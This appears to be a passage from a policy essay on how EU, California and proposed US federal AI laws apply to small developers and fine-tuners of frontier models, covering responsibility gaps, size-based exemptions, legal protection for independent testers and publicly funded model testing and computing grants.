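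American law is less clear about this firm. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, which the firm has not done. The FRONTIER Act applies to an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The natural reading is that developers count only the computation they did themselves. But if the bill counts all the computation used to produce the model, the firm has trained a frontier model, and so has anyone who briefly fine-tunes the same weights. That reading would expose hobbyists to fines meant for large laboratories, so Congress should rule it out explicitly.

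| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person fine-tuning at home (1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP) | No duties as a model provider | None | None |
| University group (1.2 × 10²³) | Probably none; at most a copyright policy and data summary | None | None |
| Nonprofit (2 × 10²⁵) | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None | None |
| Small firm (10²⁴ added to a 1.5 × 10²⁶ model) | No duties as a model provider | None | Probably none, but the wording is unclear |

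### Where nobody is responsible

The nonprofit has the heaviest duties of the four, and the small firm may have the most dangerous model. The company that trained the original model has duties for that model in Europe, but it did not do the extra training and may not know about it. When it assessed the risks of release, it would have to consider what others might do with its weights, but nobody would have to test the version the small firm published. Even the original company's own duties are hard to enforce if it has no office or assets in the country concerned.

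Europe's one-third rule also lets people spend more on modifying a stronger model before they become its provider. The limit is about $210,000 for a model that took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP model, and over $100 million for the model in the example. The rule makes some sense as a measure of who did most of the work but little as a measure of danger, because the right training can greatly change a model's behaviour for very little money, as it did with s1.

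Responsibility can also be lost when several people work on a model in turn. One person removes a model's refusals, another combines it with a second model, a third compresses the result and a fourth connects it to a command line. None of them comes near a threshold, and the fourth may not know what the first did. In an open collective, many people contribute to one model and there may be no organisation to notify. The Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, which works for a workshop like BigScience but less well for people on a chat server known only by their user names.

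A modest improvement would be to ask anyone who publishes a modified version of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to state which model they modified and whether they changed its safeguards. This would take a few minutes and could be part of a model hub's upload page. Officials would not need to read every notice, but they could look up the relevant ones after an incident. People with criminal plans would ignore the rule, and it would not help with unpublished models, but it would give whoever uses or modifies the model next information that is often missing now.

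The FRONTIER Act may require developers of open frontier models to report changes that other people make to them. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights. If an open model's licence forbids removing the safeguards, the developer might have 72 hours to report each uncensored copy it learns about. A developer could avoid this duty by using a licence that allows any modification, which is unlikely to be what the sponsors want.

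### Whether to exempt small developers

Compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to the developer's size. Suppose an independent audit costs $50,000. That is 0.005% of the $1 billion that a developer must spend to reach the federal bill's middle tier, but nearly a quarter of the cost of a $210,000 training run. A two-person project that had to pay for an audit would probably stop publishing or shut down. Larger companies would then face fewer competitors, and might support strict rules partly for that reason.

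Inconsistent state laws could also impose particularly heavy costs on smaller businesses, according to Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel this in December, using conflicting rules on checking users' ages as an example. His point is fair for online services in general, but it is a poor argument against the state laws on frontier models, since no small business trains a model with $210 million worth of computing power.

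Another reason to exempt small developers is that most of them add little to what people can already download. Officials who had to read reports about thousands of harmless adapters would have less time for the few models that could cause harm.

A model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, not on its developer's revenue. A nonprofit's model gives an attacker the same help as an equally capable one from a large company. The attacker may prefer the nonprofit's model if its weights are available and its use isn't monitored. Developers with little money are also the least able to pay for harm they cause, so the threat of lawsuits deters them least, and exempting them from safety rules removes another protection. As training becomes cheaper, an exemption based on developer size will cover increasingly capable models.

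These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because small developers still mostly don't build dangerous models. Exempting a developer whose model is much less capable than the best public one sacrifices almost no safety. A small developer whose model would be the most capable available to download should get help with the tests rather than an exemption from them. The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act follows this logic by requiring basic reports from every developer above the compute threshold and reserving audits for those with money. Its weakness is that only wealthy organisations can reach the threshold.

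### Legal protection for testers

Governments can also make safe behaviour easier without imposing new duties, for example by protecting people who look for faults in other developers' models. Many companies' terms of service forbid users to make a model produce harmful content, which testers have to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues describe how the fear of losing an account or being sued discourages independent research. They ask companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. To keep abusers from passing as researchers, an independent body could approve testers in advance or hear appeals from people whose accounts a company has closed.

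The law so far gives independent AI testing only limited protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute, but a study of whether a chatbot gives racist answers or weapons advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mostly from other sources, such as companies' terms of service. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for careful testing. However, the code is voluntary, and this promise covers only models with systemic risk. Britain's legal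 defence for people who test models covers only tests for abuse images and requires official permission.

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. Officials would have to review reports from developers, but could choose whether to review those from the public. The Canary Institute criticizes the bill for omitting the June draft's whistleblower protection, without which an employee could lose their job for reporting an incident.

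To get this kind of protection, a two-person project would have to keep a record of its tests, stay away from other users' data, tell the developer about a serious flaw and wait a reasonable time before publishing. Security researchers already do these things routinely, and they take almost no money or effort. The protection would not help with tests of open-weight models, which nobody needs a company's permission to examine, and a company's promise cannot protect a tester from criminal law.

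### Shared tests and public computers

The UK's AI Security Institute has published Inspect, a free program for testing language models that a small team can use on a rented chip. Some tests need virologists or professional hackers, and a project without them needs somebody else to run those tests. A public laboratory could do this for anyone whose model was a serious candidate to be the most capable open one in its field, and return a short report before release. The laboratory would already have the experts and the secret test questions, so testing each extra model would cost much less than setting up a new testing programme.

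The two developers would need to send their weights, describe how they trained the model and wait perhaps two or three weeks. They would also need to trust the laboratory not to leak the model. The service would have to be selective, because if the developers of only one in a thousand new repositories on Hugging Face asked for an expert test, it would receive more than 2,400 requests a year. Developers of ordinary fine-tuned models could use automatic tests instead.

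Testing small developers' models would need funding, and the FRONTIER Act charges large developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them. The Act also creates a market for licensed assessors, who must be independent of the AI industry and would work for the very largest companies. Congress could require assessors, as a condition of their licence, to test a few small developers' models at a reduced price. That would spread expertise, though assessors might give this work to their least experienced staff.

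Public computing grants give governments more influence over projects before they start. A government that lends computing power knows who is using it and for what, and it can set conditions that would be intrusive if they applied to everyone. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could set such conditions now. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, although the work depends on funding from the legislature. Both programmes could vary their conditions by project. A team training a translation model might only need to document its data, while a team training on viral genomes might have to filter them and agree on a release plan.

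Grant conditions have to be light enough that developers will accept them. A grant of $20,000 pays for about 6,700 H100-hours, enough for a run of nearly 10²² FLOP. A two-person team would gladly spend a few days on a data summary and a set of refusal tests in return. If meeting the conditions took three months, the team would do better to rent the chips itself, and the government would know nothing about the project. The conditions also apply only to developers who seek public money. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a home computer has little reason to apply for a grant.
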